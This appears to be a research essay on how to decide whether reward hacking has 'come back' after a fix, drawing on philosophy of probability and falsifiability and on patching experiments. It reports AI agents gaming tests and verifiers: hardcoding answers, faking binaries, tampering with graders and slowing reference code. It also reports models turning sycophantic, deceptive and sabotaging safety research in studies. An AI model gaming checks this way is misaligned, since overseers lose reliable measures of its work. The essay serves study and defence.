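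Gabor and colleagues consider heuristic solutions misaligned but do not count them as reward hacking, because such a program might be an honest best effort. Under Thaman's rules, a partial solution that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is special-casing, and therefore an exploit. When GPT-5 judged Claude Sonnet 4's runs, it marked 4.5% as strict reward hacking, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included. A fix that eliminated every strict case but no heuristic solutions would have ended reward hacking under the narrower definition, but reduced it by less than a fifth under the broader one.

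The benchmarks are more alike in how they treat failed attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes hardcoded the answers to a few tests and still failed others that it could see. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking, and Thaman also counts attempts to crash the grader, even though these never earn credit. Both counts are therefore broader than the usual definition, which requires a high score.

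In nine of the *EvilGenie* problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hardcoded answers in four of those nine, but in only one of the other 145. Correcting the tests for those nine problems might therefore remove most of the agent's recorded reward hacking without changing the agent. Gabor and colleagues point out that an agent may have done something useful if it edits a faulty test to accept every correct answer.

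There is no standard number of sub-categories either. Besides Thaman's six and the three in *EvilGenie*, the *Terminal Wrench* dataset has eleven, and EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with 26 exploit types. Anyone who claims that an exploit "of the same type" came back needs to specify which set of types they are using.

### Evidence for a common cause

A broad category could still be useful if the failures in it shared a cause, because all of them would be likely to return after a fix that left the cause in place.

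Thaman's results are some evidence that different kinds of reward hacking reflect a general willingness to take shortcuts. The benchmark has four families of tasks, which range from building data pipelines to searching server logs. Apart from ties, the 13 models rank in the same order in all four, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with no exploits, to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with the most. If each kind of shortcut were a separate habit, we might expect a model to be among the worst in one family and among the best in another. But all four families come from one benchmark with similar graders and files, and the models favoured different exploits. GPT-4o mostly used leakage and proxy gaming, while o3 mostly used tampering and sequence manipulation.

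Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested whether learning one kind of hacking encourages another. They trained a "Hacker" model on one kind of task at a time to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a detector, then measured its behaviour on the other kinds. Training on code gaming (hardcoding answers or manipulating tests) raised sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagreed) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training had directly rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

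This is the most direct evidence of a shared cause, and it links behaviours as different as flattering a user and rigging a test. Its main weakness is that the lower figures come from the model before it had any reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of learning to cheat from those of further training in general. For example, a model that had become less sure of its facts would also give up correct answers more readily. A copy trained for equally long on honest coding would have been a better baseline.

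In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about reward hacking strategies, through specially written documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. Once the model had learned to hack these environments, it also became misaligned in other ways, including deception and sabotaging safety research.

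That result supports a common cause, but it doesn't support "reward hacking" as the category. If behaviours belong together because learning one encourages the others, then sabotage belongs with them too, and the category should be something like "misaligned behaviour". The spread is also not inevitable. It shrank when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable (inoculation prompting), though Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why this works. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports that models can learn to hack without the wider effects.

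How far reward hacking spreads may also depend on the model. EleutherAI had trouble getting Qwen 3 models to learn it through reinforcement learning, and suspected that these models tend not to carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. If EleutherAI's suspicion is right, "hacking coding problems" may describe a single disposition in GPT-OSS but several separate habits in Qwen 3.

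### Evidence against

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one kind of hacking could recognise another. Their detector, the "Auditor", uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate whether a response is genuine or exploitative. They measured its performance by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine response. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

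The Auditor averaged an AUC of 0.82 on the kind of hacking it was trained to detect. Detectors transferred well between sycophancy and length bias (earning reward with longer answers), with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. They transferred poorly between either of these and code gaming, in both directions, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, which is not much better than guessing.

The same research found that training on code gaming increases sycophancy, but that a code-gaming detector can barely recognise sycophancy. These findings are compatible because a detector recognises signs, and one cause can produce very different signs, just as a single infection can cause a rash in one patient and a cough in another. The detector's poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence against a common cause than it may seem, though it does show that a fix that works by recognising exploits may cover only part of the category.

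The fixes also transferred to some extent. Beigi and colleagues used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses during training. Without it, the model gamed 61.3% of coding tasks. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy brought this down to 48.2%, and one trained on all three kinds of hacking brought it down to 21.4%. The sycophancy Auditor therefore achieved about a third of the reduction achieved with relevant examples. If developers had used the sycophancy Auditor and found that their model still gamed nearly half its coding tasks, they could say that reward hacking had survived the fix, but they would be judging the Auditor mainly on a kind of hacking it hadn't been trained to recognise.

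Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming also call for different remedies. The obvious remedy for the goblins is a reward model that doesn't favour them. Better rewards and tighter environments also help with task gaming when faulty rewards caused it. For other cases of task gaming, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests working on the model's character so that it is less determined to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat, which wouldn't help with the goblins.

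### When the broad label is fair

The broad label is fair to use when asking whether a score can be trusted. A benchmark score is misleading if the agent read the answers, rewrote the tests or found a shortcut that the designers had missed, whether or not these have a common cause. Someone who uses the score to choose a model can fairly count all of them, and say that the problem came back if any of them did. Goblins would count here only if they distorted the score.

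The label is also fair for judging a fix meant to change a model's general willingness to cheat. If developers train a model to admit defeat and it then fakes success by a new method, the fix has failed. It would help to know whether hacking spreads between tasks in that model, as it seems to in GPT-OSS. If it doesn't, the new exploit may be a separate habit that the developers had not trained against.

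When a fix changes only a single verifier or reward model, the broad label mostly groups unlike behaviours. If the maintainers of task 1219 add a check for the fake binary and the same model later learns to flatter its users, both behaviours fit Rogero's definition, but nobody had reason to expect a check on a display server to prevent flattery.

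## Is there a correct level of description, and when is a recurrence claim unfalsifiable?

If the broad label is fair for some questions and misleading for others, perhaps no single level of description is correct. Philosophers have looked for a correct level in several related problems without agreeing on one, but their attempts show why some tempting answers fail.

### The reference-class problem

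The logician John Venn pointed out in 1876 that every thing or event has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). If we estimate his chance of living to sixty-one from the records for fifty-year-old Englishmen, we get a different answer than if we use the records for people with consumption. Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class, where the reference class is the group we assign a case to when we judge its probability.

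Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If John Smith is a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, records of other such men are a better guide to him than records of fifty-year-old Englishmen in general, provided there are enough of them. But suppose there are good figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen and for people with consumption, and none for people in both groups. Neither class contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. Reichenbach thought no formula could, and that the only remedy was to collect data on the overlap.

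The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that versions of this difficulty affect the main rival definitions of probability as well as the definition of probability as frequency. If probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, someone has to say which features belong to the set-up. If it is a person's degree of belief, and beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, someone has to say which frequencies. The problem doesn't arise if beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, but Hájek objected that such a theory can't explain why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

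Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as basic. John Smith then has no unconditional probability of reaching sixty-one, only one probability given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has consumption. This removes the puzzle about which number is the real one, but Hájek conceded that it doesn't settle which number John Smith should act on.

The same approach works for recurrence. Whether a failure came back depends on the failure category used. But the maintainers of task 1219 still need to know which category to use when they judge their patch.

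Their problem is also harder than Venn's in one respect. Reasoning from a reference class has a standard form: if a proportion p of Fs are Gs and this case is an F, the chance that it is a G is p. With John Smith, people disagree about F, but G (being alive at sixty-one) is clear. With a recurrence claim, F is the group of later runs, which depends on the models, tasks and period somebody chooses, and G is "repeats the failure", which is defined by the failure category. The choice of category therefore determines both which events count and how frequent they are.

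Broadening F can raise or lower the frequency, but broadening G can never lower it, because every event in the narrower category also belongs to the broader one. Someone who hopes to find a recurrence therefore has a reason to broaden G.

Reichenbach's rule doesn't help with G because narrowing G changes the question, whereas narrowing F lets us use more information to answer the same question.

Statistical methods have made some progress on the reference class problem, which is the problem of deciding which cases to group together when making a prediction. The philosopher James Franklin has proposed that the ideal class contains every case that shares all the relevant features with the case in question, where a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it. For example, the number of bathrooms is relevant to a house's price, but the owner's eye colour isn't. *Resolving the Reference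 Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem for someone making many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A company with records of hundreds of fixes could use such tools to learn which models and tasks resemble each other. But the tools need a definite outcome to predict, and the failure category defines that outcome.

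### The generality problem

A closer parallel comes from the theory of knowledge. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it was produced by a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process has to be reliable.

In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree nearby and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular chain of events in Smith's eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no rate of success. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this chain belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. It is also a case of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable, and of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually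 hopeless. (The obstruction here is the window.)

An agent's run on task 1219 also happens only once, so only a type of run can recur. The run with the fake binary belongs to many types, just as Smith's belief does.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution, and each applies to failure categories. The first is that the choice of type must be principled. They compare reliabilism without such a principle to the theory that the "suitable type" of horse wins races, where each winner's suitable features are picked out only after the race. That theory explains nothing because it can be made to fit any result. Someone who reads the logs after a patch, finds a new exploit and then decides that it is "basically the same thing" is also choosing the type after seeing the result.

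The classifications must also be defensible, since a rule that always picks out a type may still pick silly ones. The rule also must not assume the answer. Conee and Feldman imagine a reliabilist who recognises only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". The verdicts would be plausible, but they would depend entirely on judgements about evidence. The equivalent for fixes is the category "failures that this fix should have prevented", which assumes that we already know what the fix should have prevented.

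Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak", and count this against reliabilism. Bishop replied in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that some version of the difficulty afflicts every plausible theory of justification, much as Hájek had argued about probability. Conee (2013) answered in *The specificity of the generality problem* by setting out a version specific to process reliabilism. An overview on PhilArchive reports no settled view on whether any proposed solution works.

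### Which categories support prediction

Nelson Goodman approached categories through prediction. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well. But "green" leads us to expect that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while "grue" leads us to expect that they will be blue.

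Failure categories can be grue-like too. Suppose someone defines a failure as "using a fake binary before the patch, or flattering a user after it". Every case recorded before the patch fits this definition as well as it fits "using a fake binary". The first flattering answer after the patch then counts as a recurrence, which nobody would accept, although no rule of logic forbids it.

Goodman argued that we should prefer "entrenched" categories, meaning those that people have often used in past predictions. He thought that a category is right because it is entrenched, not the other way round. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Goodman's answer is particularly weak for AI failures, because most of their categories are only a few years old. "Reward hacking" is probably the most entrenched, and it covers failures as different as goblins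 and cyberattacks.

Goodman's question is still a good one to ask about a category: does seeing some of its members tell us what to expect of the others? Beigi and colleagues' results suggest that the answer can depend on what we are trying to predict. A category that includes both sycophancy and code gaming is bad for predicting what a detector will catch, but may be better for predicting what training will encourage.

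### Can the causal mechanism settle it?

The most natural reply is that two exploits are the same failure if the same mechanism produces them, just as two fevers are the same illness if the same germ causes them.

This reply excludes some bad categories. Fake binaries and flattery share hardly any mechanism, so the grue-like category that combines them fails. The reply also gives people something to investigate besides the meanings of words, and software security uses a causal test of this kind. But reliabilists tried the same reply, and Conee and Feldman's objections apply here too.

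Their example is a pot of water that someone brings to the boil at sea level. The event can be described as boiling water at sea-level pressure, as boiling water, or as boiling a liquid. Each description is accurate and corresponds to a real physical regularity, so the phrase "the mechanism" doesn't pick out one of them.

The fake binary is like the pot. It passed for all of these reasons:

1. The verifier relied on a program that the agent could replace.
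2. The verifier relied on parts of the system that the agent could alter, including programs, package records and files.
3. The verifier looked for signs of a working display without establishing that there was one.
4. The agent was looking for any way to pass.

Under the first description, fake packages are a different failure. Under the second, they are the same failure, but reading the answers from an unguarded file is a different one, because the agent alters nothing. The third description also covers reading the answers, and the fourth covers every way of cheating on any task. The mechanism therefore narrows the choice to a series of increasingly broad categories, but doesn't determine which one to use.

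Conee and Feldman also consider insisting on the most specific mechanism, and find that it gives a unique type but the wrong verdicts. They imagine Jones, who believes that the magic number for elms is nine. Jones counts the distinctive notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have leaves like that, so this exact process always gives the right answer, and under the theory Jones's numerology rates as highly as an expert's knowledge. A maximally specific mechanism similarly makes fixes look more successful than they are, because no two runs are exactly alike and so no later failure would count as a recurrence.

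Another suggestion is to use whichever mechanism appears in the best explanation. Conee and Feldman answer that an explanation's value depends on its purpose. A narrow explanation may be better for some purposes and a broad one for others.

That is a serious objection to reliabilism, which needs one type to settle whether a belief is justified. It is much less serious for the maintainers of task 1219, because they have a particular purpose. They claimed that their change would accomplish something, and that claim can determine the level of description. If they claimed only that agents can no longer replace the reporting program, then an agent that passes with fake packages has not brought the failure back. If they claimed that agents can no longer fake the display, then that agent has brought it back, even though the patch does exactly what its code was meant to do.

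A test that counts two exploits as the same failure if a single change would stop both has to limit which changes to consider, because switching off the agent would stop every exploit. That limit again comes from what the developers were trying to do.

Probably no level of description is correct for every purpose, but a level can be wrong for a given claim. For example, it is a mistake to judge a narrow patch by everything called reward hacking, or to judge an announcement that "agents no longer cheat" by a single exploit.

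### Claims that no observation could refute

Choosing a category isn't enough to make a recurrence claim testable. Karl Popper distinguished strictly universal statements, such as "All ravens are black", from strictly existential ones, such as "There are white ravens". One white raven would refute the first and verify the second, but nothing could refute the second, because nobody can search all of space and time to establish that there are no white ravens.

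The claim that "some new form will appear eventually" resembles the one about white ravens. It differs from a strictly existential statement in Popper's sense because it concerns a particular system, and the wait for a new form will end if the maintainers retire task 1219. But while the task remains in use, no number of clean runs can contradict the claim, because "eventually" has no deadline and "some new form" could be anything.

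Popper compared natural laws to prohibitions because they rule something out and can therefore be refuted. "This exact exploit will not return" is refutable, but it rules out very little. "No exploit in this family will return" rules out more, and "no agent will ever cheat again" rules out so much that it is almost certainly false. A broader category therefore makes it riskier to predict that a fix will hold and safer to predict that the failure will return.

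The table uses the earlier worked example of 500 runs after a completely effective fix. The maintainers should expect one sibling exploit if there is no substitution, and eleven if half of the blocked attempts move to sibling exploits.

| Claim | What would refute it | Chance of refutation, no substitution | Chance of refutation, half of attempts move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some new exploit will get through eventually | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
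| The fake binary will not pass in the next 500 runs | One fake binary that passes | 0 | 0 |
| At least one agent will reward hack in the next 500 runs | 500 clean runs | 0.25% | 0.00001% |
| Agents will use sibling exploits in at least four of the next 500 runs | Three sibling events or fewer | 98% | 0.5% |

The first three claims are certain or nearly certain to hold whether or not agents switched to other exploits. The fourth adds a family, a window and a minimum rate. It will almost certainly fail if no agents switched and almost certainly hold if half of the attempts moved to other exploits, so the result gives the maintainers evidence about whether agents switched.

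The fourth claim is a prediction drawn from a hypothesis about rates. If the maintainers see three sibling events, the prediction is false, but that result is only unlikely under the hypothesis that half of the attempts moved. Popper recognised that no finite series of observations strictly contradicts a statement of probability. He proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists neglect extreme improbabilities and treat a hypothesis as refuted when they can reproduce a result that it makes extremely improbable. If a second independent batch of 500 runs also produced three sibling events or fewer, the chance of both results under the hypothesis would be about 1 in 40,000. The maintainers should decide what level of improbability they will neglect before they look at the results, because otherwise they could always attribute a failed prediction to bad luck.

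An existential claim can also become testable as part of a richer theory. Popper's example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Attempts to find it failed until chemists could look for properties predicted by Niels Bohr's theory. The nearest unblocked strategy argument could similarly make a claim about exploits testable. On its own, the claim that "agents will find another way" gives maintainers no clue where to look. But if the argument is right, the next exploit should differ from the last by roughly the minimum needed to escape the patch. If someone supplied a measure of similarity in advance, a long run of new exploits that were nothing like the blocked ones would count against the argument.

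### Unfalsifiable, false or rescued

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. For example, "Some new exploit will get through eventually" is probably true of most tasks that many agents attempt. But it is equally consistent with a fix that cut cheating by three quarters and a fix that did nothing, so it doesn't help anyone judge either fix.

Supporters of a claim can also keep it after it fails a test by changing what it means. Suppose a critic predicts at least four sibling events, defined as fake packages or fake processes, and the maintainers see two. The critic then notices that three agents read the answers from a file, calls this a way of faking the evidence too, and counts five. The original prediction was falsifiable and turned out false, and the critic replaced it with a different one after seeing the results.

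Optimists can also make a claim unfalsifiable by definition. Popper discussed the view, which he attributed to Hans Cornelius, that lead's melting point is part of the definition of lead, so a substance just like lead but with a different melting point would not be lead. Under that definition, the statement about lead's melting point can never be wrong. Nor can "Our patches always hold" if anything that gets past a patch is, by definition, a different exploit.

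Popper allowed people to change their definitions if they did so openly and tested the result as a new theory. So the critic may adopt the wider family, but has to test it on runs other than the ones that suggested it. Popper similarly accepted extra assumptions brought in to save a theory only if they made it more testable.

*Science versus Pseudoscience* (Lilienfeld, Lynn and Ammirati, 2015) notes that when a new psychotherapy does badly in a trial, its supporters may blame poorly trained therapists. That explanation could be true, but they need to test it separately. Lilienfeld and colleagues add that few scientists accept falsifiability as a necessary or sufficient test of science, partly because scientists can almost always blame some other assumption for a failed prediction. They find the philosopher Imre Lakatos more helpful. He thought that revising a theory's assumptions after a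 failed prediction was acceptable if the theory could then predict more, and a bad sign if the revision only accommodated the unwelcome result. His approach still gives no strict rule for judging a theory with mixed results.

Supporters of the nearest unblocked strategy argument can make this kind of retreat. If no new exploit follows a patch, they can say that the system isn't capable enough yet. Growing capability is part of Arbital's original account, so this reply isn't an afterthought. But unless they state what level of capability is enough, they can use it to explain away any number of clean runs. They could make the argument testable by predicting that, after the same patch on the same tasks, more capable models will move a larger share of their blocked attempts to other exploits. If that doesn't happen, they can no longer cite capability to explain the clean runs.

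### The charge against AI risk arguments

Critics of AI risk arguments have made almost exactly this charge of unfalsifiability. In *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Hickey criticized Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for listing many separate routes to extinction. Hickey complained that if one route is blocked, "a new one will pop up", and in a later comment compared refuting a single path to chopping off a hydra's head.

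Richard Kennaway replied that aeroplanes can also go wrong in many ways, and that preventing one fatal defect leaves others, yet nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable. This is a good answer to the idea that a claim is flawed because it allows many routes to failure. But safety engineers can also say how often each defect occurs and check whether an inspection made it less common. Critics can't make a similar check on a list of routes that doesn't include how often each one occurs.

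Another commenter said that unless the list of scenarios is infinite, a critic can go through them one at a time and reject the whole argument if all of them are implausible. This works for a fixed list, but the nearest unblocked strategy argument applies precisely when nobody can list the alternatives, so a critic of that argument needs a claim about how often new exploits appear. The same commenter added that experts disagree about what counts as evidence because they disagree about which reference class to use, and suggested that they agree beforehand on which observations would make Bostrom's claims more or less likely.

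Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a different charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They accuse the pair of always finding that new evidence fits their old views, either by reinterpreting past claims or because the claims were vague enough to fit anything. Barnett and colleagues say the result is the same either way. That may be true of a theory's predictive record, but the two accusations need different evidence. A critic who alleges reinterpretation has to produce an earlier statement with a definite meaning and show that the meaning changed, while one who alleges vagueness has to show that the statement never had a definite meaning.

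The dispute is also about whether the success of patches today is evidence that they will work on future models. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time. On this view, success on today's models is only weak evidence. Barnett and colleagues reply that capabilities will probably grow through many intermediate stages, which will let developers observe and correct failures. If so, a prediction that patches will start to fail at some stage could be tested along the way, provided its supporters name the stage.

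As an example of success, Barnett and colleagues write that language models became "dramatically more controllable" from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI deployed them, observed problems and patched them. This may well be true, but "controllable" is as broad as "reward hacking", and they give no rate for any particular failure before and after its patch. They also name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because current systems already do it. Both statements can be true if patches made failures less frequent without eliminating them, but a reader would need the rates to check this.

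## What do patching experiments show at different levels of description?

Several teams have measured how often failures come back after a fix by patching a verifier or a set of rules, attacking it again and counting the attacks that still succeeded. Most report enough detail for a reader to recount the results under a broader or narrower failure category.

### Known exploits and new ones

Zhong and colleagues, who documented the three cheats on task 1219, built a patching system out of three language-model agents. In each round, a hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If an attempt succeeds, a fixer edits the verifier to block it. A solver then tries the task honestly, and the system keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The process stops when the hacker fails three times in a round, or after ten rounds. The researchers also let the hacker read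 the verifier's code, which agents normally can't see. Fixers working on different tasks could share patches, and some extra rounds only imported patches from other tasks.

One trial used KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors. Its verifier checks that the code is correct and reports its speedup over a reference program. A fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the patching. A stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the result 133 times, using fifteen exploits from public reports. An attack counted as a success if the verifier reported at least a twelvefold speedup.

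Before the patches, 62% of these attacks succeeded, and from the eighth round onwards none did. The success rate of unguided attacks, in which the model was told to cheat but had no exploit to copy, fell from 76% to 0%.

The fifteen exploits stopped working and did not return, so a failure defined as "these fifteen exploits" was fixed. But the system's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, so a failure defined as "any way to get an unearned speedup" never stopped. One of the hacker's exploits slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, which produced a reported speedup of nearly 94,000 times. Attackers who couldn't read the verifier never found that exploit in 49 attempts on the same task.

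The KernelBench figures can't show substitution. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and rescored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. They argue this is equivalent to repeating the attacks, because the attackers saw neither the verifier nor their results and so would have submitted the same code each time. That seems right, but it also means no blocked attacker could try something else.

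The system's own verdict was unreliable when its hacker was weak. In a version where the hacker couldn't read the verifier and fixers didn't share patches, the hacker gave up in the second round and the system labeled the task robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its unguided attacks, the same rate as with no patches.

### One exploit, eight exploits or a whole task

Zhong and colleagues ran a second trial on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The known exploits in this trial were eight methods that human researchers had found for interfering with the programs a verifier relies on. On each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried each exploit once and made three unguided attacks.

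| What counts as a failure | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt at a known exploit passes | 50% of attempts | 39% of attempts |
| At least one known exploit passes on a task | 100% of tasks | 92% of tasks |
| An unguided attack passes | 39% of attempts | 17% of attempts |
| At least one unguided attack passes on a task | 56% of tasks | 30% of tasks |

A maintainer who wants to know whether a task is safe from known exploits would conclude from the second row that the patches did almost nothing. Much of this result comes from counting every task on which at least one attack succeeded. If eight attempts were independent and each had a 39% chance of success, 98% of tasks would have at least one success. Even the small drop from 100% to 92% may be exaggerated, because the 100% figure pools three batches of attacks on the unpatched verifiers, which gave the attacker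 more chances. For unguided attacks, the same pooling raises the share of unpatched tasks with a success from 56% to 70%.

Narrowing the category to a single exploit doesn't make the patches look better here. Success rates fell for all eight exploits, by 2 to 15 percentage points, but none of these drops is statistically clear after correcting for eight comparisons. The combined drop is clear, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 5,000 trials if the patches had no effect. A narrow category favours a fix that stops the exploit completely, but if the patch only makes the exploit less reliable, the category contains too few events to show that anything changed.

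Some patches made one kind of failure rarer and another more common. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier but fixers still shared patches, unguided attacks fell from 36% to 17% (excluding solutions that a judge model deemed honest). Success with the known exploits rose from 43% to 51%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixers left these exploits open because the hacker had never tried that kind, and that the patches added machinery the exploits could use. Similarly, new rules in Eurisko's naval wargame created new loopholes. The rise in success with known exploits isn't substitution, because the attackers were following instructions to use them and had not switched from anything else.

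A later version of the method did much better. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first move the verifier into a separate workspace that the agent can't touch, and copy across only the files the agent is supposed to produce. The hacker and fixer then take turns as before. The table gives the results when Claude Opus 5 attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks that a weaker model had patched.

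| What the attacker has | Successful attempts, before | Successful attempts, after | Tasks with a success, before | Tasks with a success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploit to copy | 69.9% | 12.1% | 87.3% | 17.6% |
| A known exploit to copy | 95.4% | 5.2% | 100% | 6.9% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 63.1% | 100% | 71.6% |

The same patched tasks therefore look nearly secure against known exploits but badly insecure against an attacker who can read the verifier. Moving the verifier accounts for much of this gap. That step alone cut the success rate of known exploits to 18%, but attackers who could read the verifier still succeeded 96% of the time. It blocked most of the family of exploits that tamper with the verifier, but hardly affected exploits that put misleading content in the files the verifier has to read.

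After the move, attackers with a known exploit did worse than attackers with no guidance. Zeng and colleagues suggest that static advice loses relevance as the environment changes. A low success rate for old exploits may therefore partly reflect an outdated list.

Zeng and colleagues also report that Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks across three benchmarks without guidance, and that after patching, 201 of these had no successful attack in three attempts. Three attempts is a short test, because if one attack in five still worked on some task, all three would fail about half the time.

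### Honest work that a patch blocks

A verifier that rejects everything has no exploits, so any count of failures after a patch needs a count of honest solutions beside it.

KernelBench came close to this extreme. To save money, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver agent with one fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard method of submitting custom code, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that method along with the exploits. At the end of the run, the verifier rejected every exploit and every honest submission from both test models.

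The researchers then asked the fixer to loosen the checks that had blocked honest work. Honest pass rates returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7, and all the attacks still failed. But when they loosened the fifth-round verifier in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's unguided attacks rose from 0% to 61%. At that stage, the patches had blocked cheating only through checks that also blocked honest work.

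On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, even though a solver agent checked each patch. In one task, the agent has to debug a statistical model. The fixer added tests that compare the model's intermediate calculations with a reference. These tests catch agents that fake the final result, but they also reject honest agents that use a slightly different formula.

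Zeng and colleagues added a review of each patch and replayed known honest solutions against it, after which Opus 5's honest success rate fell only from 93% to 91%. They also tried a single repair based on up to fifteen successful attacks collected in advance. With the checks for honest solutions in place, 83% of attacks still succeeded when Opus 5 could read the verifier. Without the checks, 73% of attacks succeeded, but honest success fell to 83%. Repeated rounds of attack and repair lowered the attack success rate to 63% with hardly any loss of honest work. This is good evidence that patching one exploit at a time can be worthwhile even when new exploits keep appearing.

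Patching the verifier cannot fix some tasks. One Terminal Bench task tells the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container where the tests run, ordinary deletion leaves exactly the same traces, so no check there can detect whether the agent skipped the overwriting. The exploit will remain until someone redesigns the environment.

### Old loopholes in new words

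In the verifier experiments, exploits differ in what an agent does to a computer. Liu and colleagues studied exploits that are written plans, and it is much harder to tell whether two plans are the same exploit.

SocioHack is a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before legislators or companies closed known loopholes. A language model is trained by reinforcement learning to write plans for someone operating under the rules, and a simulator scores the outcome. After each round, another model turns every successful loophole into a new written rule. Plans that break any of the accumulated rules get zero reward.

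Most training runs lasted ten rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100. The model found 219 distinct loopholes across those five runs, and the system added 198 rules.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
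| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |

A failure defined as "finding some loophole" kept returning for all 100 rounds, but the rules mostly worked if the failure is defined as "finding a loophole as profitable as the best early ones". Scores usually peaked early and then declined, and in the last round, no plans passed in four of the five systems.

The fixes look less successful when failures are grouped by mechanism than when they are judged by score. Liu and colleagues report that later, low-scoring plans often kept an old mechanism while sounding more compliant, and name the patent and credit-card systems as examples. The nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts this. But without a count for each mechanism, it is unclear how many of the 219 loopholes were reworded versions of old ones.

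Counting failures by mechanism requires a way to tell whether two failures share the same mechanism. For the real regulations, Liu and colleagues asked a judge model whether a plan exploited the same weakness that a historical amendment had closed. To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The judge matched the final label on 93 of the 100 pairs.

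Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The judge rated 50 of the 100 pairs "the same", and 51 had that as their final label. Two raters answering at random in those proportions would agree on 0.50 × 0.51 + 0.50 × 0.49 = 0.50 of the pairs. So kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

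This is a good score for the judge, but the two people agreed with each other less well. They disagreed in one case out of six about whether the weakness was the same, even though they could see both the plan and the amendment. If each of them also labelled about half the pairs as the same weakness, their kappa was only about 0.66. The check also compared plans with amendments, not later plans with earlier ones, so it only indirectly supports the claim that old mechanisms came back.

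A single plan can also match several amendments. One airline plan combined so many tricks, from booking a longer route and leaving early to comparing fuel surcharges, that the judge matched it to nine of the ten historical amendments. If that plan appeared after a patch, it could count as one recurrence or as nine.

Liu and colleagues also used a test that depends less on how someone interprets a plan. They pooled the loopholes found by several search methods, closed the most common one with a rule, checked which others still worked, and repeated this for five rounds. Loopholes closed by the same rule have something in common, even if they look different. Many apparently independent loopholes from one method, an evolutionary search that combines and mutates earlier plans, quickly stopped working as the shared rules accumulated. Those found by reinforcement learning lasted much longer.

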